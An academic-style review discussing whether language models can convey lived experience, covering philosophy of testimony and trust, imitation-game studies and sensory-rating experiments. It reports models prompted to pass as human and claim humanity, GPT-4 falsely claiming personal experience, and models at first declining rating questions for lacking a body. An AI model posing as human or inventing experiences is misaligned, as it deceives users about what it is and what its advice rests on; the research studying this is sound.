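The philosopher L. A. Paul is more pessimistic about testimony. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which you multiply the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that people who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it will be like cannot make this calculation. The experience is "epistemically transformative", meaning that you can't know what it is like until you have had it, so you can't assign it a value. It is often also "personally transformative", because it changes what you care about most.

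Paul says flatly that other parents could not tell you what having a child would be like for you. Even a perfect duplicate of you who had a child first probably couldn't tell you enough. In a passage from a later book, quoted in The Marginalian (2017), Paul imagines that your friends have become vampires. They may recommend becoming one, but they now have vampires' preferences.

Someone with severe bowel disease faces a more realistic version of this when they must choose between a stoma and more years of drugs. People who have had a stoma and say they would never go back may be right about their own lives, but what they want may also have changed.

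Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that you can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. In their example, a funfair has a Mystery Closet that offers an extremely rare experience. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all greatly valued it, so Mary has excellent reason to go in, though she has no idea what happens inside. Likewise, most people know that torture would be terrible, even though they have never suffered it.

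Reports that disagree can also guide a choice. Suppose half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half find it slightly nauseating. If Mary values liking it at 2 and nausea at −1, the expected value of trying it is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 she gets from not trying it. Paul would object to these values because being told that something is delicious or disgusting doesn't tell you how intense it will be, and Paul thinks only experience can. That worry is fair for durian, because a small change in the numbers would change the decision, but not for torture.

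Dougherty and colleagues also separate two kinds of ignorance that Paul tends to discuss together. A person may not know what an experience is like, or may not know which of several experiences they will have. Probabilities are meant for the second kind, which is probably more urgent for many patients. They want to know whether the bag will leak and whether their partner will mind.

Surveys of parents can help people decide whether to have a child. But Paul finds it bizarre for someone who has always expected to be miserable as a parent to have a child because surveys show that parents are satisfied. Dougherty and colleagues disagree, because they see the surveys as evidence that the person was wrong about themselves.

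Such data should influence a person more when the people surveyed closely resemble them, and Dougherty and colleagues concede that evidence about big decisions is often sparse or messy. A single friend can describe one outcome, what it was like and how their own wishes changed, but can't say how common any of this is. A model that finds a good survey can report the proportions.

### What self-help groups add to a single story

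In her 1976 article on self-help groups, Thomasina Borkman contrasted experiential knowledge with what people learn by reasoning or from information others give them. According to Fréel and colleagues, Borkman gave experiential knowledge the same authority as professional knowledge and described it as practical, holistic and focused on what to do now. Her concept also included the holder's conviction that the knowledge is true. That conviction helps explain why a peer can reassure people when a leaflet can't, but people can be just as certain of false beliefs.

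Borkman treated experiential expertise as the further skill of using one's experience to handle the problem. Two people who have both been sober for ten years can differ greatly in this skill. She also thought groups matter because members who hear many accounts can see which parts of their own experience are common and which are peculiar to them. Noorani, Karlsson and Borkman later described mutual aid groups as cultivating experiential knowledge, which suggests members develop it together over time.

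Borkman's contrast between experience and other people's information is less sharp in practice, because what members of self-help groups learn never comes purely from their own experience. In Japan, self-help groups for bereaved people formed partly in reaction to professionals who applied stage models of grief, yet members commonly use terms from popular psychology, such as "trauma" and "psychological wounds".

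Later writers have divided experiential knowledge much as the debate about Mary did. Fréel and colleagues cite accounts on which it combines knowing facts, knowing how to do things, and acquaintance through the body, and on which expertise includes using all of these in a particular situation. These accounts offer one answer to Dings and Strijbos's worry that sharing the stories would make the person who lived them superfluous. A model has more stories than any group, but a group can watch what happens to a member who takes its advice and then change the advice.

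### Who notices, and who is believed

Standpoint theory offers a different reason to listen to people with experience. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it from Marx's idea that workers can see things about a factory that its owners have no need to notice. Similarly, a pool manager can work for years without noticing problems with the changing rooms that swimmers with a stoma discover on their first visit. Most standpoint theorists think that people in such a position achieve a standpoint only by thinking critically about their situation, usually together with others who share it.

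Even when people in that position do see more, others may not believe them. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a listener give a speaker less credit than they deserve. One of Fricker's examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black. She also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts. For example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had happened, and officials refused the claim. "Sexual harassment" became the name after women in her position met and compared their experiences.

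Institutions can also invite people to speak and then ignore them. Fréel and colleagues describe organisations that use personal stories to show that they are inclusive without changing who controls money and decisions. Fréel and colleagues want authority to shift to whoever knows most about the question at hand, but they don't ask professionals to defer to patients on everything.

A language model could reduce some of this injustice, because it can bring up what patients say about a treatment without reacting to anyone's accent or diagnosis. But it learned from a written record in which the same prejudices affected who got published and whose complaints doctors recorded as anxiety. And if a problem has no name yet, the model may have had little text about it to learn from. Wood, for example, would probably have got more help from the other women than from anything written by 1974.

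### The case against deferring to experience

One life is a very small sample. If a method fails 95% of the people who try it, one person in twenty can still truthfully say it worked for them.

Collecting more stories helps only if the people who tell them are typical. Suppose 100 people try to stop drinking using the same method, and 20 are still sober a year later. If half of those 20 write about it online, and only 5% of the other 80 do, a reader will find ten successes and four failures. A method that worked for 20% will seem to have worked for 71%. A model trained on those posts learns the same error, and a thousand times as many posts would not remove it. Sometimes the people with the most important lesson cannot write at all, as when a climber dies in an accident.

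People also misjudge causes, as the MMR parents did. They tend to try a new skin powder when the soreness is at its worst, which is when it often improves anyway, and then they credit the powder.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò raised a more political objection in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). People who want to do right by a disadvantaged group often defer to whichever member of it is in the room. But that person usually got there through education, money or connections that most of the group lack. Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably makes people wise, and thinks that deference lets everyone else avoid responsibility for getting the answer right. When lead contaminated the water in Flint, Michigan, the residents mainly needed to get it out, which required allies who could test water as well as people who would listen. For a language model, the equivalent of Táíwò's room is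 the text its developers could collect, which overrepresents people with the time, health and confidence to write.

People can give good advice about something they haven't been through. Many good midwives, for example, have never given birth. *Communicating your point of view* (Faulkner, 2022) discusses the view that nobody can learn what giving birth is like by reading someone's birth story, and attending births may well not teach it either. But a midwife who has attended 500 births knows how much labours vary, which a mother of one does not. Women in labour rely on that knowledge even when they would also like to talk to somebody who has given birth.

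The midwife example only partly supports the case for models. Like a midwife, a model has information about far more cases than any one patient. But the midwife was present for her cases, saw what happened after she gave advice, and was corrected by colleagues when she was wrong. Nancy Sherman, a philosopher discussed in Cath's article, is a closer comparison because she has never been to war and learned about it from interviews with hundreds of veterans. Unlike a model, though, she chose whom to interview and could ask another question when an answer puzzled her.

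### Reliance, trust and judging an expert

A midwife is also answerable to the woman she advises, so the woman can trust her as well as rely on her. Annette Baier illustrated the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. Baier thought that people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill towards them, which is why trust can be betrayed.

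In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. A helpline volunteer can have such a commitment without particularly liking the caller. Hawley's account is easier to apply to models because nobody has to decide whether a model has goodwill, but somebody still has to hold the commitment. A company can promise that its model won't invent a life story, and customers and courts can hold the company to that promise. The user then relies on the model and trusts the company, much as a sailor relies on a tide table and trusts the office that printed it.

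A person can be committed and still incompetent. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't directly judge experts' reasons can choose between them. He suggested looking at how well they argue, whether other experts agree with them, what their credentials are, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Some of this evidence is weaker for models. Models can argue fluently for wrong answers as well as right ones. Goldman pointed out that agreement adds little when one person repeats another, and two models that learned from similar text are not independent. The developer's commercial interests are also relevant. A track record is the best evidence, because a novice can check some predictions without understanding how the expert made them. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when forecast,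 and the swimmer can see whether the sticker keeps the filter dry. It takes much longer to check "you'll feel like yourself in a year", and few human peers have a record of how their advice turned out either.

### Whether a model's words are testimony

Philosophers disagree about when you are entitled to believe what someone tells you, such as a neighbour you have just met who says the main road is closed. Some think you need only have no reason for doubt. Others, called reductionists, think you need positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. DuVall (2026), in the thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applies both views to models, along with a third that mixes them. DuVall concludes that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances but not as a credible ordinary testifier on any of the three views, so its word alone does not justify a belief. In the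 introduction, DuVall takes a milder position, that a hearer can trust a model's testimony if they do a lot of checking. DuVall also argues that Goldman's criteria for expertise may work for people but do not fit models.

Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, proposes a procedure that shows the difficulty. As DuVall describes it, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why this speaker said this now, and believes the speaker if that explanation includes sincerity and competence. A friend who reports a flying saucer may be joking or mistaken. If a model tells a widower that many people feel relief when a spouse dies after a long illness, part of the explanation is that many people have written this, which is a reason to believe it, but another part may be that raters preferred comforting answers, which doesn't support the claim.

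Whether such a sentence is testimony depends on what testimony requires of a speaker. Ori Freiman (2024) argues that standard theories exclude machines by assuming a human speaker, and proposes a category of "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a human's. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI Assertion* (2025), argue that current models do not assert anything, because an asserter must be open to sanction by the people it talks to. A third view is that the model passes on other people's words. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) compare large models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned.

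The third view fits advice from lived experience best. When a model correctly explains how to dry an adhesive plate, it is because people with stomas found out and wrote it down. But someone who passes on testimony can normally say whose it was, and a model answering from its training usually can't, so its answer is closer to hearsay. Freiman's category describes how people experience the answer, which helps to explain why they believe it but doesn't make it more reliable. Butlin and Viebahn identify a lack of accountability when a model says "I was scared too", because no one in the conversation can hold it to the claim.

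### Conditions a model could meet

A model could in principle meet several of the conditions for a good adviser in these arguments. It could give proportions from surveys instead of impressions, name the people whose accounts it is using, and ask what the user has already been through. Developers could build a track record for the model by following what happened to people who took its advice. They could also make enforceable commitments about what the model will claim, which would meet Hawley's condition for trust, though users would be trusting the developers rather than the model.

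The knowledge Mary gains is a harder case. By Cath's definition, only someone who has had a stoma can have gold-standard knowledge of living with one. But Lewis thought experience was only the best way to gain the abilities involved, and that magic or a future neuroscience could in principle produce them without it. If he was right, a model might learn to predict how something new will feel to people who live with a stoma, which is the part of those abilities that advice depends on. Researchers can test whether a model can do this by comparing its predictions with what those people report.

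Standing remains out of reach, so a model can offer that kind of reassurance only by pointing to a person who got through it.

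## Imitation games: can an outsider or a machine pass as someone who has been there?

A language model can't have the standing of someone who has lived through an experience, but it may still sound like someone who has. Sociologists use the imitation game to test how convincing an outsider can sound. The judge usually belongs to the group being imitated, such as people blind since early childhood, and puts the same written questions to the outsider and to a real member.

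### How the game works

In *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Segersven and Mannila trace the imitation game to a Victorian parlour game in which a man might pretend to be a woman. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested a version, now called the Turing test, that replaced the pretender with a machine. He thought this posed a more practical question than whether machines can think. In the late 1980s Collins ran games with men and women to show that women were better at catching men who pretended to be women, but he did not succeed. He and Evans began using the game to test interactional expertise in 2004.

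Judges in the sociologists' version write their own questions, typically six to eight, and try to ask about things that members would know and outsiders wouldn't. They also say how sure they are and why. Researchers then combine the verdicts into an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

An imitation game can be scored by subtracting the number of incorrect verdicts from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. A verdict counts as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. The resulting ratio is 1 if every judge is right and −1 if every judge is wrong, and guessing would be expected to produce 0. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested a language model in Finland with 36 judges. Of the final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect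 and 3 were undecided, which gives a ratio of (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03. If 27 had been correct and 9 incorrect, the ratio would have been 0.5.

A ratio near zero is weaker evidence of guessing when few people took part. The Finnish judges each scored 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.97, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. The result is consistent with guessing, but also with judges picking out the human as often as two times in three.

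### People who pass as each other

In games published in 2006, Collins, Evans and two colleagues asked colour-blind people to pass as having normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch (the ability to name a musical note just from hearing it) to pass as having it. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, the colour-blind pretenders were indistinguishable from people with normal colour vision, but the people without perfect pitch could not pass. Neither group had the experience it claimed, so a lack of experience can't be the whole reason the second group failed. Collins and Evans attributed the difference to how much of the relevant talk each group had heard. Colour-blind people hear and use the names of colours all their lives, while most people seldom talk with anyone who has perfect pitch. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because most colour-blind people do see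 some colours.

If passing depends on exposure to a group's talk, a model should pass more easily as a member of a group that writes a lot in public than as a member of one that doesn't.

In one version of Collins and Evans's game, a blind judge questioned a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. In the other, the roles were reversed. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the blind pretenders did better than the sighted ones. The usual explanation is that blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while most sighted people have little contact with blind people. But growing up among the people you imitate doesn't guarantee success. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier games in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, raised in Finland, found it difficult to pass as majority Finns.

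The best-known example of an outsider passing is Collins's own. After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, he answered questions as if he were one of them, and in 2006 *Nature* reported the result under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". *Expertise revisited I* notes that the rules banned mathematical and algebraic questions, and that nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised his PhD and what the supervisor wore. The researchers also edited the dialogues to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers.

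The ban on mathematics drew the most criticism. In Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, the reviewer pointed out that a single mathematical problem would have exposed Collins. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. Collins, however, had asked physicists how much mathematical understanding they used when they last read a paper, and concluded that a physicist can follow and judge work in the field without being an accomplished mathematician. Both may be right, since reading a paper is a different task from running an experiment.

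Another of the reviewer's objections matters more for advice. He would rather have a physicist from a different field referee a technical paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the test, because doing any physics teaches general lessons about instruments and data. Similarly, someone who has lived with a feeding tube for ten years would probably fail an imitation game as a stoma patient, but might give a new stoma patient better advice than a fluent outsider would on sleeping with equipment attached or explaining it to a new partner.

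Removing style from Collins's test makes it a better test of judgement, because the judges can rely only on content. But leaving out personal questions excludes much of what an experienced peer has and an outsider lacks, which makes the test weaker for lived experience.

### Crossing a street without sight

Arsal and colleagues changed the game so that every judge saw the same material. They asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to think aloud while imagining crossing the road at a junction with traffic lights. Each person did this once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group, which gave 32 descriptions. The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists (professionals who train blind people to get around, with 13 years' experience on average) and 136 sighted people who had little contact with blind people.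 They read the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

The scores below measure sensitivity, or how well judges tell genuine accounts from pretended ones after allowing for any general tendency to answer "genuine". A score of zero is no better than chance. A judge without that tendency who scores 0.94 is right about 68% of the time, and one who scores 0.44 is right about 59% of the time.

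| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Blind judges were the best at catching sighted pretenders, as Collins and Evans would expect. But sighted judges also caught the blind pretenders, which doesn't fit the idea that a lifetime of hearing sighted people talk is enough to pass as sighted. Arsal and colleagues suggest that a sighted person can get some notion of being blind by shutting their eyes, while a person blind from birth cannot try out seeing. The format doesn't explain why the blind pretenders were caught, because judges could not ask follow-up questions, which Arsal and colleagues think make a pretender more likely to be caught.

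The specialists' score casts doubt on the idea that professional contact teaches people to judge as an insider would. They did better than other sighted people, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Arsal and colleagues only had them judge, so nobody knows whether they could have passed as blind themselves. They may also be excellent teachers of street crossing, which the experiment did not test.

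Some of the judges' success may have come from the length of the descriptions. Blind people's genuine descriptions averaged 338 words and sighted people's imitations averaged 184, so a judge could have done fairly well by trusting the longer ones.

The content differed too. One blind participant wanted the cars in the nearest lane to be going straight ahead, because they would shield a pedestrian from drivers turning left. The same person recommended finishing a crossing even if the light changes, since a driver who stopped for you may already be moving off behind you. A sighted pretender talked sensibly about listening for traffic, waiting for the beeping signal and feeling for painted lines with a cane, but mentioned neither of these points. These omissions weakened the answer as advice as well as imitation, because a newly blind pedestrian who relied on it could get hurt.

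### Language models as pretenders

Scholars used to argue mostly about why machines would fail. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that could pass his test would be intelligent, but thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass it.

Language models now pass as human in ordinary conversation. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. Its prompt, the instructions it got before the conversation started, told it to play a particular kind of person. The older GPT-4 passed as human 49.7% of the time with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. Segersven and Henttonen note that models in this line of work passed only with an elaborate prompt written by researchers. The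 design of the test also matters. Temtsin (2025) reported in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player version with no time limit.

Passing as a climber in front of climbers is a different test from passing as a person. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) report a pilot study in which climbers asked questions they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of conversation, but its answers about experience, particularly about the body, gave it away. Segersven and Mannila add that the model had the jargon and the facts but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

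This result is the closest imitation games come to supporting people who doubt a model's advice on lived experience. However, it comes from a pilot with a 2023 model, and it doesn't show how much a climber loses by taking advice from something that can't sound frightened. Someone who freezes ten metres up needs to know how others got moving again, and a model could explain that correctly in words no climber would use. But an adviser that poorly understands how fear feels may give a sensible instruction that a frightened beginner can't follow.

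Segersven and Mannila also describe an exchange from a game with professional programmers. The judge asked what each respondent does when stuck on a task. The model described understanding the problem, checking the error messages, breaking the problem into parts, searching the documentation or the web and, if necessary, asking colleagues. The human said it depended on the problem, and that they looked at existing code or used a search engine before asking a colleague likely to know the topic. The judge correctly picked the human, partly because the model's answer, with all its commas, read like a list.

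A junior programmer would have done about as well with either answer. The model mentioned error messages, while the human said which colleague to ask. The judge's point about commas was a good way to spot a machine but had nothing to do with whether the advice would help.

### A model passes in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2, the model they tested, to fail because developers have much less Finnish than English text to train on, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the standard written language. The 36 participants played online in May 2026, each acting both as a judge and as the human respondent for another judge. Judges could ask anything but had to ask at least three questions, and they had no time limit.

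The researchers described the experiment to a model and asked it to suggest a prompt, so that their own skill at writing prompts would not affect the result. The suggested prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, is sometimes unsure, forgets details and claims to be human if asked. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed the kind of clue that may have helped Arsal and colleagues' judges. They accept that this may have made the model's task easier.

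The final verdicts had a ratio of 0.03. Judges also gave a verdict after each question. Of these 178 verdicts, 66 were correct, 70 were incorrect and 42 were undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these verdicts by the judges' written reasons.

| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Style, grammar and slang | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and emotions | 73 | 0.14 |
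| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Bodily and sensory contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on style did worse than chance. Sixteen of them took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, in 23 verdicts altogether, of which only 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer was not to stress about what others think and to do the things you like even if they are a bit embarrassing. The other was to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the first to be the human's because it had a missing comma and a slangy verb, and ignored how much more specific the second was.

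Style used to be a good clue to whether someone had lived experience, but a model can now produce a patient forum's abbreviations on request. In earlier games between people, Segersven found that style was consistently the most accurate clue, because outsiders tend to get a group's way of talking slightly wrong. People who read patient forums have probably relied on it too, since somebody who used the regulars' abbreviations and jokes had usually spent time as a patient or close to one.

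Looking for a personal self helped slightly, while looking for bodily experience made no difference. But 14 verdicts are too few to show that questions about the body never work. The participants were also members of the general public with no special bodily experience in common, whereas climbers can ask each other what happens to their forearms near the top of a long route. The Finnish test also used a newer model than the climbing study, so the two results don't contradict each other, and nobody knows yet whether ChatGPT 5.2 would have fooled the climbers.

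Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. Judges who had looked for a personal self at least once were less confident at the end, even though that approach worked better than going by style. People's confidence that they have spotted a machine is therefore a poor guide to whether they have.

### Fooling strangers and fooling friends

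Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task: imitating one particular person in front of people who know them. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages, and 20 of that researcher's friends and colleagues took part. Judges correctly picked the researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, an identification ratio of 0.30. In 7 of 10 other rounds, they picked the system as the researcher over a friend pretending to be the researcher. With so few rounds, chance could explain either result. The game also gives players a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so that judges can't identify the researcher by asking about shared memories, such as last year's birthday present.

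Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, which used a volunteer's message archive and asked people to rank possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Current methods failed with the volunteer's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. People looking for advice online are nearly always strangers to whoever is giving it. A regular on a stoma forum might notice that nobody remembers a member who claims to have been there for ten years, but a newcomer who finds that member's post through a search engine would not.

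### How much a pass or a failure says about advice

Segersven and Henttonen say that whether a model passes depends on its competence in the subject, its prompt, how many recognisable signs of membership the real members share, and how well the judges understand what models can do. Of these, only the model's competence has much to do with whether its advice is good.

Passing as someone who has had an experience doesn't show that one has had it, either. *Blind man's bluff and the Turing test* (Clifton, 2004) argues that a person blind from birth could, with enough preparation, pass as sighted by playing a "lying game", repeating what sighted people say about sensations the blind person has never had. A model that passes as a widower is likewise repeating what widowed people say about grief, without having grieved.

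Still, passing is evidence of knowledge, since a pretender who survives a dozen searching questions from practitioners must know a lot that is true. How strong the evidence is depends on what the judges asked and how they decided. Collins's judges looked only at the substance of his answers, so his pass is fair evidence that he understood the physics, apart from the mathematics. Most of the Finnish judges' verdicts rested on style or on signs of a personal self, and a model could produce both convincingly and still give bad advice about grief or drinking.

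Some of what helps a model pass would make it a worse adviser. Under the prompt in the Finnish test, the model's aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful", and it was allowed to be evasive and inconsistent. Somebody with sore skin around a new stoma needs helpful, direct and consistent advice.

A failure is just as hard to interpret. The model may have had a poor prompt or been a year or two old; GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 got very different results in Jones and Bergen's tests. An honest model would also fail. If a climber asks about fear, it might reply that it has never climbed, but that climbers who write about fear mostly recommend practising short falls with a partner they trust. Admitting that it has never climbed loses the game, but its answer may still be more useful than the other player's.

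### Asking practitioners to judge the advice

Collins and Evans suggest that someone who could not pass should ask which questions they would get wrong, and whether those gaps undermine what they want to say. An outsider who can't describe the smell of a hospital ward may still be right about adhesive plates. French later argued, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

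A better test for advice would keep the practitioners as judges but ask them to assess the answers rather than guess who wrote them. Researchers could collect questions that people with a new stoma have asked, and get answers from a model and from people who have had a stoma for years. They would edit the answers to a similar length and style, as Collins's colleagues did, so that judges couldn't identify the source from punctuation or slang. Other experienced people would then say whether they would follow each answer, what in it was wrong or risky, what was missing, and what they would have wanted to know before replying.

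A researcher could already run a small trial with Arsal and colleagues' descriptions of crossing the street, asking blind judges which accounts they would let a newly blind friend follow rather than which were genuine. The judges might rate the account of the pretender who waits for the beeping signal as safe but incomplete, which is more useful to know than that its writer is sighted. The software for the Finnish games is open to the public and already collects a reason for every verdict, so it might need little more than a new question on the judge's screen.

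A practitioner judging advice knows one body well and may mark down a trick that works for somebody else's. Every answer would therefore need several judges, and the researchers should report disagreements between them instead of averaging them away. Clinicians would also have to check any claims about causes, because a whole group of practitioners can get those wrong.

The test should also let judges reply. Collins showed that he understood the physicists' detectors by knowing what to ask next, and a judge with a stoma could test a model's understanding in a similar way by changing one detail. After a good answer about swimming pools, the judge might say that the bag held in the water but came loose in the sauna afterwards. The judge could then see whether the model responds with a question about how long they were in the sauna or just repeats its advice about the pool.

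## Measurements of what models capture of bodily and group experience

Judges in an imitation game react to a whole conversation, so their verdicts reveal little about which parts of an experience a model has learned from text. Psychologists can ask narrower questions, such as whether a model can estimate how strongly people experience a rose through smell. Computer scientists have also tested whether a model speaking as a person with impaired vision sounds like people with impaired vision or like other people imagining them.

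### What blind people learn about colour from talk

Colour is a good test of what language can teach, because people born blind can't learn about it by touch or hearing. The US National Eye Institute (2021) describes a common view, going back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could learn that tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes experiments in which Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this view with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

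The participants named common colours for 54 kinds of object. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. But the two groups reasoned alike about whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but thought two books were less likely to. They also made similar guesses about objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power. When they explained why objects like stop signs have the colours they do, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. These results are nearly the opposite of Locke's view, since the blind participants had missed some of the arbitrary facts but understood the reasons behind colours.

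In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Half were things that work better with many colours, such as a fairy tale book, and half were similar things that don't, such as an instruction manual.

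The researchers measured agreement with correlations, where 1 means two sets of answers put the objects in the same order and 0 means the sets are unrelated. Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with the combined answers of 40 other sighted people. The figure for blind people was 0.59. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the answers of individuals in both groups.

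GPT-4 and the blind participants made different mistakes. GPT-4 can supply arbitrary facts that they often don't know, for example that axolotls are pink. But it gave scrapbooking tape far more colours, relative to the other objects, than either group of people did. Blind participants tended to explain their answers by what an object is for, and one said an instruction manual would need a single colour "to be easy to find among other booklets". GPT-4 sometimes gave this kind of explanation too, but its answer about instruction manuals included "Most I've seen usually have a base color". This was a false claim of experience, and nothing in the task called for it.

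Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 understood causes or relied on a very large memory. This matters for advice because a model that has memorised where the filter sticker goes can pass that on, but a swimmer who wants to use the sauna afterwards needs an adviser that can reason from why the filter must stay dry.

### Rating words for touch, smell and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM and an early Gemini. The people's ratings came from two existing surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Some scales measured how good, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, or by moving each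 of five parts of the body.

When the researchers first asked about senses and movement, they kept getting the answer that the model had no biological body and so could not experience what the word referred to. They then reworded the questions to ask to what extent "human beings" experience each thing.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is and 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine. The correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for hand and arm movements (0.66), though these were among its better results for the body. Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that the model fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six of these were GPT-4's. This pattern fits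 the pilot study in which climbers caught ChatGPT-4 out on questions about the body.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was hardest. People may seldom describe it in words, or understanding it may depend more on having a body. If the first reason is right, video of people changing their bags could help a model a lot, but the second problem would be harder to fix.

None of these scales covers pain. The closest is the one for sensations inside the body. On that scale, GPT-4 agreed with individuals about as well as they agreed with each other, while the other three models did much worse. But identifying hunger as a sensation inside the body is very different from telling somebody whether the ache around their new stoma is usual.

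Training on images as well as text seemed to help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both, improved on their text-only predecessors most on the scales closely related to vision, including touch. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and the companies published few details.

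### Newer models, and what they leave out unless asked

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports similar tests on 21 models, several of them among the newest in early 2026. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. In another, they listed the first four things they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", followed by "hug, friends, joy, sun". Another model then sorted the answers into sensations and movement, feelings and internal states, social life, and simple word associations. Chlapanis and colleagues compared the mix of categories for each noun with the mix in people's lists. Sorting some of the lists by hand barely changed the results.

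The table shows how closely three leading models matched people. Two separate groups of people, each the size of those in the original studies (about 24 per word for the ratings and ten for the lists), should agree with each other at about 0.87 on the ratings and 0.97 on the lists.

| Model | Rating the senses | Rating movement | Rating emotion, morality and thought | Listing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
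| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Most of the weakness on the senses that Xu and colleagues found has disappeared, at least for ratings. The ability to process images may not explain the improvement, since two Alibaba models with that ability did worse on the ratings than their text-only counterparts, though the pairs may differ in other ways too. Model size clearly mattered, as the smallest tested version of Google's Gemma 3 had a correlation of −0.09 on the senses and the largest had 0.70. Newer models may also have seen the published human ratings during training.

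The low scores for movement are harder to interpret because they come from a single scale. A mid-sized Gemma scored 0.69 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12, but the smaller model is unlikely to capture more about movement. The gap may only reflect different readings of an odd question.

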